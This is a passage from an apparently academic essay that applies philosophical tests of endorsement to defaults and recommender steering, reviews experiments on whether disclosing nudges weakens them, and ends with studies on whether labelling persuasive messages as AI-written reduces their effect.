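| Christman (1991) | The person as the desire develops | How it is developing | Attending to the process | Not resisting | The desire not developing |
| Christman (2005) | The person now, with unimpaired reflection | The history of the trait | Reflecting on one trait at a time | No deep alienation from the trait | Not stated |
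| Williams | The group, after criticism | How they came to hold the belief | A series of critical questions | Keeping the belief | Giving it up |

Bovens retells an old example about people who add an expensive radio when they buy a car. They would never have bought the same radio at the same price a day later. When someone points this out, people typically try to be more consistent. Some do this by deciding against the radio, and others by deciding that it would be worth buying the next day too. Buyers who know about the influence can see that something is wrong with how they choose, but not which choice to correct.

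### A welcome default and a cultivated taste

Ruth's new employer pays 5% of her salary into a pension unless she opts out. She has meant to start a pension for years, but has never got round to filling in the forms. When a colleague explains that the firm enrols people automatically because most won't bother to opt out, she is delighted.

Martin likes documentaries. His streaming service earns more from reality shows, so over twenty months it gradually shifts his recommendations towards them. He ends up preferring reality shows and finding documentaries dull. When someone shows him a full record of what the service did, he says he's glad it happened.

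Both people have learned about the influence and approve of it, but the tests don't treat them alike.

| Test | Ruth's pension | Martin's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Passes | Fails if announcing the plan would make viewers resist |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Passes | Depends on when the service has to defend the plan |
| Bovens | Passes | Fails, because Martin can't spot the steering |
| Wood | Unclear | Probably fails |
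| Christman (1991) | Passes | Fails if he would have resisted |
| Christman (2005) | Passes | Passes |
| Williams | Passes on saving, may fail on the 5% | Fails for beliefs about the shows, silent on enjoyment |

Wood's test gives no clear verdict on Ruth's case. Ruth likes the result, but she got it by doing nothing, and few people would, with a clear head, endorse inertia as a way to make financial decisions. Bovens similarly argues that people who go along with nudges are acting on rules they can't identify with. But Ruth could sensibly endorse a policy of letting reasonable defaults take care of dull paperwork. Her pension passes the test only if she was following that policy rather than simply failing to act.

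Bovens would also hesitate to say that someone like Ruth genuinely prefers to save if she would fail to join the pension at her next job because she had to fill in a form there. Her choice would last only as long as the default did. However, he worries less about nudges that correct inertia than about nudges towards things people don't consider good for them.

Williams's test separates two of Ruth's beliefs. She has her own reasons to think she should save, but if she also believes that 5% is enough, that may be only because the firm picked that figure. Suppose the firm matches what employees pay in, so that a higher default would cost it money. It would then have a reason to pick a low figure whether or not 5% is enough, so the default would give Ruth little evidence about what she needs. The missing comparison also matters here, because Ruth happily accepts 5% when the alternative is no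 pension, but she might object if she knew that the firm had considered 8%, or a form that made her choose a number.

In Martin's case, the answer depends on when the question is asked. If the service had announced at the start that it planned to change viewers' tastes because this would be profitable, many of them would have objected. Twenty months later, with a large audience that loves reality shows, it might easily defend the plan in public. Thaler and Sunstein's principle doesn't settle whether the plan must be defensible at the start or only later. Bovens's condition is stricter here. Martin can see that the service recommended a reality show on Tuesday, but he can't see what it would have recommended without the plan, so he can't detect the steering even if he watches carefully.

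The 1991 version of Christman's test is ambiguous about timing in another way. Suppose Martin's taste is measured on a scale from 0 (only documentaries) to 100 (only reality shows), and he would resist any plan to move him more than 5 points from where he stands at the time. He starts at 10, and the service moves him 4 points a month. He would accept each step if someone told him about it that month, and after twenty months he would be at 90. But he would have refused if someone had told him at the start about the whole move of 80 points. It isn't clear whether attending to the process means considering each step as it happens or the whole move at the start.

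The 2005 version asks only whether Martin, knowing the history, now feels deeply alienated from his taste. He doesn't, so it passes.

Bovens would probably agree that Martin's new preference is genuine. He compares people whose choices have changed to the fox in the fable, who stops liking the grapes he can't reach. If the fox still likes juicy fruit in general, his dislike of these grapes doesn't fit the rest of his preferences, and Bovens hesitates to say that he has really changed. The fox has really changed if he stops liking all juicy fruit and still dislikes it when someone lowers the vine. Martin's new taste fits his other preferences, and it would probably outlast the steering. Bovens isn't generally troubled when people acquire preferences non-autonomously, but he admits to being slightly nervous when a nudge leads people away from what they took to be in their interest.

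That nervousness seems justified. Christman argues in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* that someone can manipulate a person, or even her entire life, so thoroughly that all her desires fit together. She would then lack the conflicting desires that might alert her to a half-finished manipulation.

### Approval that the influence produced

Martin's approval shows that he likes his new taste. It is poor evidence that the influence was acceptable, because changing his taste was bound to change how he viewed the influence. An influencer that aims to pass the test could change what the person approves of instead of improving its own behaviour.

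Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that an influence is acceptable. If it doesn't affect people's judgement, 90% of them will approve of it when it is acceptable and 20% when it isn't. Hearing that one of them approves then raises the chance that it is acceptable to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the influence instead makes people more likely to approve of it, so that the figures are 98% and 90%, hearing that one of them approves raises the chance only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.9), or about 52%. If approval were equally likely whether or not the influence was acceptable, it would be no evidence.

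Disapproval remains informative in this example. If someone still objects after an influence that makes nearly everybody approve, the chance that the influence is acceptable falls from 50% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1), or 17%. But only 10% of people object even when the influence is unacceptable, so the test misses most bad influences of this kind. Failing it is still much more informative than passing it. Kant's warning about powerful rulers implies the same asymmetry, though for a different reason. According to Quante, however, Christman means the conditions in his own test to be generally sufficient for autonomy, so that meeting all of them counts in a desire's favour.

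Christman knew about the circularity problem from the start. In 1980 Robert Young had suggested that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman replies in *Autonomy and Personal History* that strong enough conditioning can produce an identification that survives this knowledge. The kidnapped revolutionary disavows her devotion only because her captors didn't condition her thoroughly enough, and if they had, she would be grateful for the kidnapping when she learned about it.

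One could resist the argument about evidence by saying that approving of a desire on reflection is what makes it yours, rather than evidence of anything further. Christman has some sympathy for this view, since he thinks that for any strange way of forming choices, you could imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. But Martin would have disapproved twenty months ago and approves today, so a defender of this view still has to explain why his present judgment should override his earlier one.

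#### Asking what supports the belief

Williams has a more interesting answer. He doesn't ask disadvantaged people whether they feel comfortable with their beliefs, but has them look for what supports those beliefs. They begin by believing that their society is basically just, and they reason roughly as follows:

1. We believe this only because members of the more powerful group, our instructors, trained us to.
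2. The instructors' authority comes from the system, so they are in a position to vouch for its justice only if it really is just.
3. There are perfectly good explanations of why they would believe in their own authority, and teach us what they do, even if the system were unjust.
4. So their teaching gives us no reason to believe that the system is just.

This argument applies whether or not the instructors have also made people content, because contentment doesn't supply the missing support for the belief. Williams thinks these people will do more than doubt what they were taught. They already know that the instructors are better off than they are, so once the justification has gone, the teaching looks like a method of control.

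The argument also explains why ordinary teaching passes the test, even though schools use power over children and Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction". It's hard to see why anyone would bother to teach false geography, and geography lessons suggest ways to check what the teacher says. A belief caused by somebody with power becomes suspect when it also serves that person's interests and has no support except their say-so.

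The test works well for beliefs but less well for tastes. If Martin thinks that reality shows are better television because the service kept recommending them, he can notice that it would have recommended them whether or not they were better. But he doesn't need anyone's authority to enjoy a programme, so he may still enjoy it after learning that the service has none. Williams extends the test from justice to other moral beliefs, but a taste involves no claim that criticism could leave unsupported.

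His answer also has demanding premises. The word "only" in the first step is a claim about causes, and Williams warns that you can't establish it just by showing that the belief suits the powerful. The people judging also have to be able to ask the questions. Williams contrasts them with the victims in *Brave New World*, whose rulers have dulled their capacity for reflection so much that questions about justice never occur to them. He condemns what the rulers do, but he doesn't think false belief best describes what is wrong.

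#### Protecting the judge

Christman answers by excluding any reflection produced by distorting factors that guarantee a particular result. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits the chance to ask questions and reach independent conclusions. This deals with the thoroughly conditioned revolutionary, because her gratitude doesn't count if the torture also determined what she would think about it.

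Christman's condition is harder to apply to Martin. He can concentrate, nobody intimidates him, and he is free to look up the arguments for documentaries. If only damage to his powers of reflection counts as distortion, his taste passes. If the new taste itself counts, because it more or less guarantees that he will approve of it, then his approval is worthless, but then so is the approval of anyone who has come to love opera through years of listening. Christman needs a way to tell distorting changes from ordinary ones, which is nearly what the test was supposed to provide. He accepts that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted to some extent.

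#### Asking the earlier self

A natural response is to ask the person as they were before the influence began, since the influence can't have shaped that answer. Goodin's account of manipulation does this by appealing to a person's "putative will", which Noggle reads as the decision the person would have made without the manipulation. Any persuasion also moves a person away from the decision they would otherwise have made, so this condition isn't enough on its own, and Goodin also requires deception.

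If the only test of an influence were whether the earlier self would accept it, a great deal of learning would fail. A boy who thinks poetry is for idiots would refuse a course that will make him love it, and a committed racist would refuse a friendship that will change his mind. Williams points out that pupils often enter education under some kind of coercion, and that a good teacher replaces the coercion with persuasion. If reluctant pupils were the judges, the best teachers would fail the test more often than dull ones, because they change their pupils more.

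A more promising approach is to ask the earlier self about the method instead of the result. The boy may hate poetry and still agree that it is good to have teachers who know more than he does and who argue openly. Martin would probably have agreed at the start to a service that learns what he enjoys, but probably not to one that changes what he enjoys to increase its revenue. This approach separates the boy's case from Martin's, and it is close to Wood's idea of endorsing a way of choosing. It doesn't work for people whose earlier selves reject good methods, such as the racist, who may not want anyone to argue with him at all.

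Requiring both selves to agree would stop influences that create their own approval, but it would also stop the racist's friend. How strict the rule should be depends on whether it is worse to allow a bad influence or to block a good one. Very little is lost by also requiring the earlier Martin's consent when a streaming service wants to earn more money, but the same rule would be disastrous for a school.

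### Influences that knowledge spoils

Endorsement tests can also condemn harmless influences. Suppose Alice's friends are planning a surprise party. They can't tell her about it without ruining it, so it seems to fail part of Kant's test, though Kant was concerned with actions that affect other people's rights, which probably excludes most parties. Such cases are a bigger problem for an account by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks someone manipulates a person if they change that person's behaviour by a series of steps that would fail if the person knew about them. Alice's friends get her to the restaurant by inventing a quiet dinner for two, which works only because she doesn't know their plan, but it would be odd to say they had manipulated her in any sense worth worrying about.

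Knowledge can weaken an influence by giving people a reason to reject it, or simply by removing something the influence needs. If Alice finds out, she may be touched by the plan and sorry that she has ruined it. Bovens points out that the same thing happens when people nudge themselves. A man on a diet who puts the carrots at the front of his fridge has plainly accepted the influence, but it works best if he forgets about it.

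The retained share, meaning the fraction of an influence's effect that remains after disclosure, doesn't show whether people endorse the influence. If a notice reduces the effect of a default to a fifth, most of the people the default would have moved may have objected to it, or the notice may have spoiled something they wanted. Even a retained share of 1 doesn't show endorsement, since people may have read the notice and not cared.

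Reflecting on a commitment can damage it. Christman describes a woman who tells her long-time partner at breakfast that she has been reflecting on whether their relationship is worth it. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may badly shake them both. Christman thinks something similar can happen inside one person, when questioning a commitment weakens it without turning up anything against it. People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they reflect. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is married to Arabella but in love with his cousin Sue, and when he examines his feelings he mistakes them for friendly concern. If someone had encouraged that love, Jude would have been a poor judge, even on reflection, of whether to accept the influence.

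Bovens's distinction between types and instances suggests a way to get consent without spoiling the influence. People can agree to a type of influence in advance without knowing about the particular instance. Patients in a placebo-controlled trial do this when they consent to not knowing which pill they are taking. Alice's friends may remember her saying that she loves surprises, or that she would hate a surprise party. The agreement has to be reasonably specific, though. Martin presumably accepted "personalised recommendations" when he signed up, but that hardly covers a plan to change what he likes.

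If there is no agreement in advance, the influencer can explain afterwards without spoiling anything. This works for the party, which doesn't alter Alice's standards for judging parties, but it works badly for Martin because the service changed his standards. Buyers who keep a purchase after an experimenter explains how the sales pitch steered them fall between these cases, depending on how far the pitch changed what they care about.

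Some influencers will claim that disclosure would spoil a benefit when it would really give people a reason to refuse. Save More Tomorrow, one of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite schemes, asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pensions. It relies partly on the endowment effect, people's tendency to find money harder to give up once they have it. Bovens suspects that explaining this to employees might make them less willing to join. They might refuse because they had realised that they didn't want to save more, or because they did want to but had lost a useful trick for doing so. If the employer asked them a year later, their answers might not show which reason was true, because they would already have the pay rise and the endowment effect would incline them to be glad they had kept it.

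## Experiments on defaults and nudges that people are told about

Bovens's doubt about Save More Tomorrow is one case of his general prediction that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, the retained share of a nudge should usually be below 1. In 2011, a House of Lords committee thought that telling people directly about a nudge was ethically better than leaving a perceptive person to spot it. But it accepted the second option, partly because it worried that fuller disclosure might make nudges less effective.

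Most researchers who have tested this prediction wanted to know whether governments can be open about helpful nudges without losing the benefits. They therefore welcome a retained share near 1, even though it means that disclosure does little to protect customers who need protection.

### Choosing care at the end of life

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction on advance directives, forms that record which treatments people would want if they became too ill to say. They emailed Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers who had agreed to let researchers contact them, and asked them to fill in a hypothetical directive online. The volunteers were unpaid, about 50 years old on average, and more educated than most Americans.

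The form first asked volunteers whether they wanted to live as long as possible even if that meant more pain, to have relief from pain even if that meant a shorter life, or to leave the overall goal to someone else. It then asked whether they would want each of five treatments: cardiopulmonary resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a mechanical ventilator. The researchers randomly gave each volunteer a form with either the comfort answers or the life-prolonging answers already ticked. Anyone who disagreed with a ticked answer had to tick a different one and initial it.

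Some volunteers read an explanation of defaults before they began. They learned that the forms for one of the study's two groups favoured comfort, while the other group's favoured a longer life. The rest read the same explanation only after finishing. Everyone then filled in the directive again on a form with nothing ticked.

The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another. The percentages in its table of results fit four groups of 104 to 133 people, or 486 in total.

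The default made almost no difference to the overall goal people chose, so there was hardly any effect for disclosure to weaken. Among people who hadn't yet read the explanation, 81.7% chose comfort when the form favoured comfort, and 78.2% chose it when the form favoured a longer life. An earlier study of real directives had found that defaults strongly influenced patients' goals. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own well-educated volunteers may have had firmer views.

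The default affected choices about the five treatments. On average, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when a longer life was the default, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among people who read the explanation first, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%. That gap of 9.5 points is about 57% as large.

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still had an effect when it was disclosed. But its estimated effect fell by more than two-fifths, which is roughly what Bovens predicted. The evidence for both readings is weak. The groups were so small that the 7-point drop could easily be chance, and the disclosed default had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments but, individually, only on dialysis.

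On the second form, people who had just learned about the default chose again with nothing ticked, and the gap between the two groups shrank only to 11 points, about two-thirds of its original size. Those who had started with the comfort answers barely changed (46.9% to 47.3%), while those who had started with the life-prolonging answers moved towards comfort (30.2% to 36.3%). Among people who had known about the default from the start, the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 8.4. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have changed how participants thought about the treatments, but people may also have been too lazy to reconsider or have wanted to look consistent.

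The explanation was unusual because it implied that nobody was recommending anything. A hospital that favours comfort couldn't truthfully tell patients that another group was getting the opposite form. It would have to disclose its preference, which some patients would take as expert advice, while others might suspect the hospital of trying to save money. The 0.57 doesn't indicate which reaction would be more common.

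### When the default serves the person who set it

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar gave people more detailed notices. A typical notice told people that research suggests they are more likely to agree to a request in an opt-out format, and that the company had chosen this format to "nudge" them towards agreeing. This discloses the company's intent and the direction of the effect, but not its size or cause.

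In the first of seven experiments, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 decisions about which information to share with whom. They shared an average of 6.4 items when sharing was the default and 4.8 when it wasn't. In the second, online workers could fill in up to ten extra surveys for 2 cents each. They completed an average of 9.6 surveys in total when the extra ones were included by default and 7.0 when they weren't. A notice about the default did not measurably change the gap in either experiment.

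The researchers then set up a stall and offered 210 people free hot chocolate. One sign said that the drink came with whipped cream, or without it, unless people asked otherwise. On some occasions a second sign disclosed the default and its purpose. Without the second sign, 100% of people took cream when it was the default and 6% did when it wasn't. With the sign, the figures were 90% and 2%. The default's effect therefore fell from 94 points to 88, a retained share of 0.94. The 10-point drop among people offered cream by default amounts to about five people. Anyone who took a drink without reading the signs would also have got the default, so the disclosure could not have influenced them.

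Two experiments about renting a flat more closely resemble the recycling box. In the first, 779 online participants imagined choosing among 14 upgrades, each adding $2 to $10 to the monthly rent. Some saw "green" upgrades, such as low-flow taps, and others saw "premium" ones, such as brushed-copper taps. On average they took 8.8 upgrades when the rent included them by default, and 4.5 when they had to add them. The notice didn't narrow this gap, but it reduced the number of premium upgrades taken from 6.1 to 4.9, whether or not the upgrades were the default. It had no such effect on green upgrades. Both notices mentioned the higher rent, so a reminder of the cost can't fully explain the difference between premium and green upgrades.

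Steffel and colleagues conclude that disclosure doesn't weaken defaults, but whether the notice protected these imaginary tenants depends on the baseline. The premium default added about 3.4 upgrades and the notice removed about 1.2. Compared with tenants who had to opt in and saw no notice, the disclosed default added only about 2.2 upgrades, for a retained share of 0.64. (This assumes the notice had the same effect in both formats, as it appears to have had.) If the baseline is instead tenants who had to opt in and did read a notice, the retained share is about 1. The second figure isolates the effect of the default, but a tenant would care more about the first, because it reflects how much the notice lowered the bill.

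In the other flat experiment, all 817 participants were told that the landlord wanted them to take green upgrades either to help the environment or to get a tax break and "put some money back in my pockets". Either before or after they chose, he also explained how the choice format would influence them. People took about one upgrade fewer from the selfish landlord, but the default still roughly doubled the number they took, from 5.5 to 11.2, and hearing the explanation beforehand didn't detectably reduce this effect. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain these results, since 90% correctly identified the default and 87% the landlord's motive. However, participants didn't have to pay any rent, so real tenants may choose differently.

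Steffel and colleagues pooled these experiments, except the hot chocolate one, and estimated that the defaults shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations without disclosure and 1.29 with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Real money, real food and some exceptions

*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) used higher stakes than the experiments with imaginary flats and surveys that paid pennies. In this laboratory experiment, a default encouraged participants to give €8 of a €10 payment towards reducing carbon emissions, and it raised contributions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these notices significantly changed the default's effect, although in a working-paper version the researchers called the findings on the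 notice about possible influence "somewhat inconclusive".

The experiment on study length by Paunov, Wänke and Vogel, described earlier, tested separate notices about the target behaviour, the purpose and the mechanism, with only 103 to 110 people in each comparison. According to Michaelsen, at least one message increased compliance in several of the team's experiments. The team found the same pattern online in *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), where people complied more when default-setters volunteered the information.

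In a 2020 follow-up experiment, Paunov, Wänke and Vogel measured the effect of one of their earlier messages separately from that of the default. The message alone influenced people at least as much as the default did, and the two together influenced them more. A retained share above 1 in the earlier experiment may therefore show only that the message added its own effect to the default's.

Only a few experiments have involved customers making ordinary purchases. Kroese, Marchiori and De Ridder (2016) changed where healthy food was placed at a train station and found that disclosing this made no detectable difference. Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019), in *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, put fruit on a vendor's front counter, made healthy bread rolls look more attractive and presented yoghurt as a popular choice. The 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues includes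 two comparisons from this study, with samples of 589 and 1,090, which together give an estimated effect of disclosure close to zero.

Notices did weaken a few nudges. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög used a default to get online participants to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. The share who gave fell from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the default. In another experiment, a notice reduced the effect of a message about other people's choices that encouraged participants to pick a riskier lottery. Like the premium upgrades, these nudges encouraged people to spend or risk money for no obvious benefit to themselves. That may be why people resisted, but the carbon default also cost people money, and disclosure didn't weaken it.

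Retained shares for some of these experiments, calculated from the published figures, vary a good deal.

| Experiment | Content of the notice | Default's effect without notice | With notice | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, five treatments | A default exists and other people have the opposite one | 16.7 points | 9.5 points | 0.57 |
| Steffel and colleagues, hot chocolate | The aim, and people's tendency to keep defaults | 94 points | 88 points | 0.94 |
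| Steffel and colleagues, four experiments pooled | The aim and the direction of the effect | 1.16 standard deviations | 1.29 standard deviations | 1.1 |
| Steffel and colleagues, premium upgrades | The aim and the direction of the effect | 3.4 upgrades | 2.2 upgrades | 0.64 |
| Paunov and colleagues, length of study | How defaults affect behaviour | 26.9 points | 38.2 points | 1.4 |

The first three rows compare two opposite defaults that both came with a notice. The last two rows use a baseline without a notice. The pooled row includes the premium upgrades, so those two rows are not independent.

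### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews of such experiments seem to reach different conclusions. *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use* (Bruns and Paunov, 2021) counted 87 tests in 14 articles. Disclosure made nudges more effective in 33 tests, had no effect in 52 and made them less effective in 2. *‘Fear of the Light’?* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2023), a University of Southampton discussion paper, averaged 114 effects from 19 publications and found no difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges. The 2025 meta-analysis, published with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that disclosure slightly increased compliance.

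The first review counted results, while the other two averaged them. If disclosure did nothing, 87 independent tests would produce about two significant results in each direction by chance. The review found 33, but its tests come from only 14 articles and are far from independent, so this comparison overstates the evidence. Counting also gives small and large experiments equal weight, and it records "no effect" whenever an experiment was too small to detect one.

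The two meta-analyses are earlier and later versions of the same project, by the same four researchers. The Southampton version covers articles published up to September 2022 and combines behaviour with self-reports, such as how people felt about the nudge. The average effect, from a three-level model that allows for several results from one study, is 0.07 standard deviations in favour of disclosure (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.18). The later version covers articles up to 20 July 2024 and analyses behaviour separately. The average of its 55 behavioural effects is 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23. If half of people would choose an option without the notice, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations means about 5 more people in 100 would choose it with the notice.

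The two estimates are close, and their intervals overlap almost completely, though one just includes zero and the other just excludes it. Adding new studies and separating behaviour from opinions would be enough to cause such a small change.

The positive average also depends heavily on one group of studies. Disclosure increased compliance by 0.23 standard deviations in a category labelled "other", which includes Paunov's experiments, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 in the studies on the environment, health and charity. Bruns and colleagues suspect that notices asking participants to help the researchers raised the result in the "other" category. The average increase was 0.04 in studies with plans registered in advance and 0.16 in the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

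Researchers can also inflate an average by leaving disappointing results unpublished. The 2025 paper applies three corrections for this. Two estimate what a very large study would find, based on the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, and give −0.09 and −0.04. The third models how likely significant and non-significant results are to be published, and gives +0.40. If an undisclosed default shifts choices by half a standard deviation, the corrections imply retained shares of 0.82, 0.92 and 1.8, so it is unclear from the meta-analysis whether disclosure weakens or strengthens nudges on average.

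It does make a collapse in the effect unlikely. Even the lowest confidence limit from any of the corrections, −0.27, would leave nearly half of such a default's effect. But this applies only to the average, and results vary far more between studies than sampling error can explain.

The three reviews also aren't independent of one another, because Bruns and Paunov worked on all of them and each ran some of the experiments they cover. Michaelsen, who has also run several such experiments, reaches a similar conclusion by reading the studies rather than averaging their results. He thinks they show almost unanimously that nudges don't become less effective when people have a fair opportunity to detect and understand them.

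### Why a known default can still work

These results are less puzzling if defaults never depended much on people being unaware of them. People can know about a default and still keep it because switching takes effort, because they read the default as advice, or because they are attached to the current option.

Madrian and Shea (2001) attributed the power of pension defaults partly to inertia, and an employee who is told this still has to find the form and fill it in. But effort can't fully explain the effect of defaults. In Loewenstein and colleagues' second directive, everyone had to enter new answers, so changing an answer took hardly more work than repeating it, yet most of the gap remained.

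People might instead keep the default to save themselves the effort of thinking. To test this, Steffel and colleagues made some participants spend at least 60 seconds considering the premium upgrades. All the participants had read the disclosure. The extra time had no effect, and across both groups people took an average of 7.4 upgrades when the upgrades were the default and 3.4 when they weren't.

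The experiment with flats provides some indirect evidence that people read defaults as advice, as McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein argued in 2006. The default added about 5.1 green upgrades but only 3.4 premium ones, although a separate group liked the two sets equally well. Tenants may have been more willing to follow a landlord who seemed public-spirited. But defaults can work even when people don't read them as advice. Loewenstein and colleagues' notice ruled out any recommendation, and few people would treat a landlord's default as advice when he has just admitted that he wants a tax break.

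Steffel and colleagues favour the explanation that people become attached to the option they start from. They treat it as a reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss. According to query theory, people first look for reasons to keep the default, and these early reasons influence their choice more than later reasons to switch. Earlier experiments had weakened the effect of defaults by asking people to list the reasons for the alternative first.

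Steffel and colleagues then tried a more neutral task. All participants read the disclosure, and some also wrote a brief note before choosing on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. The default added 4.4 upgrades for those who only read the disclosure and 2.4 for those who also wrote notes. In a further experiment everyone wrote notes, some before choosing and others afterwards. The default added 2.0 upgrades in the first group and 3.5 in the second. In each experiment, writing notes before choosing removed a little under half of the default's effect, which the disclosure alone had not done.

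The notes were also somewhat more balanced when people wrote them before choosing, as query theory predicts, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who wrote their notes after choosing may also have been justifying the choice they had just made, in which case the notes would lean towards the default whatever had caused the choice.

To correct for a default, people who want to resist it also have to know how far it has moved them. A tenant who has chosen nine upgrades might read that defaults make people take more, but still not know how many to give back, because without the default she might have taken eight, or only four. Steffel and colleagues compare this problem to anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, even when they know that the number is irrelevant or that someone is using it to manipulate them.

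Their evidence for this explanation is that participants noticed the default, changed their opinion of the landlord and were influenced just as much. This rules out simple ignorance but not quite indifference, because a tenant can understand a landlord's trick, disapprove of it and still want the ceiling fan. A better test would be to tell her the size of the effect, which none of Steffel and colleagues' notices did. A notice such as "People take nine of these upgrades when we include them and four when we don't" would at least give her an idea of how much to correct for.

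### Do people resist?

Reactance was the main psychological reason to expect Bovens to be right, and the experiments have found little of it. If disclosed nudges provoked it, people should report feeling pressured. Michaelsen finds that people considered disclosed nudges no more pressuring or manipulative than undisclosed ones, or only slightly more. In the 2025 meta-analysis, the average effect of disclosure on such unwelcome reactions was 0.05 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Reactance should also be strongest in people who are generally prone to it, but Bruns and colleagues found no evidence in their carbon experiment that such people responded differently to the notices.

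The clearest signs of resistance are in people's behavior. Tenants took fewer premium upgrades after reading the notice, and fewer people gave to charity in Gråd and colleagues' experiment. But these reactions may not be reactance. A tenant who learns that the landlord wants to sell her expensive taps may calmly decide that they are a bad buy, which is closer to the persuasion knowledge that consumer advocates hope for.

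Disclosure could also improve people's opinion of the influencer. In the first flat experiment, participants rated the choice format fairer when they had read the notice, mostly because of the green upgrades. In the second, they were more willing to deal with the landlord again if he explained the format before they chose than if he did so afterwards (4.7 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). This was also true, though less strongly, of the landlord who wanted the tax break, and he still got nearly the full benefit of his default.

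### What the participants knew and what they had to lose

Michaelsen agrees that the experiments are evidence against Bovens's view, but he thinks they show less than they appear to, partly because people who aren't told about an influence may notice it anyway. In one experiment by Dhingra and colleagues, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and most of those students recognised it as an attempt to influence them.

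Many people also ignore or misunderstand the notice, so the two groups can end up with similar knowledge. A rough calculation shows how much this could hide the effect of knowing about the default. In the experiments mentioned earlier, the notice raised the proportion who spotted the preselected option from about a third to about 60%. If spotting it made people completely immune, the default would work on two-thirds of people without the notice and 40% with it. The retained share would be 0.6, even though the default had no effect on anyone who spotted it. If spotting it only halved the effect, the retained share would be about 0.84, which most of these experiments were too small to distinguish from 1.

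A few studies have checked whether participants understood the nudge, and Michaelsen reports that those who did seemed to behave like everyone else. This is useful evidence that understanding a nudge doesn't have a large effect on behavior. But it is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because people who read notices carefully may differ from the rest in other ways.

The notices may also have encouraged compliance for reasons that wouldn't apply to customers in a shop. In almost all the experiments with real consequences, the researcher set the default, and in many the researcher also benefited from it. Participants often came from online panels where researchers approve their work and sometimes decide whether they get paid, so a notice that made the researcher's wishes clearer gave them a reason to go along.

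Surveys of public opinion generally find that people prefer open influences to hidden ones, but as Michaelsen points out, they have usually compared different policies, such as giving people information about organ donation and enrolling them as donors automatically. Someone who prefers the information may just dislike automatic enrolment, even if the government announces it openly.

The range of cases is also narrow. Of the 117 effects in the 2025 meta-analysis, 103 concern defaults and only two come from field studies. Most of the choices were hypothetical or involved a little time or money, and most of the nudges had aims that few people would object to, such as healthier food, lower emissions, charity or help with research. Participants typically read one short message just before a single choice. None of them had to live with a lasting change like the landlord's taps, and hardly anyone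 had a reason to be angry.

The experiments still rule out the strongest version of Bovens's conjecture, that nudges work only if people don't know about them. The tenants knew what the default was, who had set it and what he wanted, and it changed their choices by several upgrades anyway. The experiments are a much worse guide to a £15 charge that a shop adds to a customer's own bill. Higher stakes and the absence of a researcher to please could both lower the retained share, but customers in a hurry may not read the notice, which would raise the share back towards 1.

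## Experiments on AI persuasion that people are told about

A default is the same for everyone, so a notice can describe it in full. A chatbot's influence depends on what it writes during the conversation, which nobody knows in advance. A notice can still tell people that they are talking to an AI, what its operator wants, or what instructions the operator gave it. Researchers who compare AI with human persuaders sometimes don't disclose even that the persuader is an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

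### Told that the source is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a simple identity disclosure. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

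On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Measured against each reader's own earlier answer, the retained share is about 1.0, and probably between 0.8 and 1.2. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. The evidence on perceived accuracy is mixed, since *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered it, though they had few broader effects.

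Nearly all the readers who were shown the label noticed and believed it, with 94.6% accepting that an AI was the author. Many of them would not have known this without the label. Among readers shown no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a message's author may matter less when the message relies on logic and evidence than when it tells a personal story. They also found that older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the AI an "expert" may have reassured people who would otherwise have distrusted it.

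The result seems to hold in conversation too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that Boissin and colleagues (2025) found AI dialogues about conspiracy theories similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or to a human.

### Shown the chatbot's instructions

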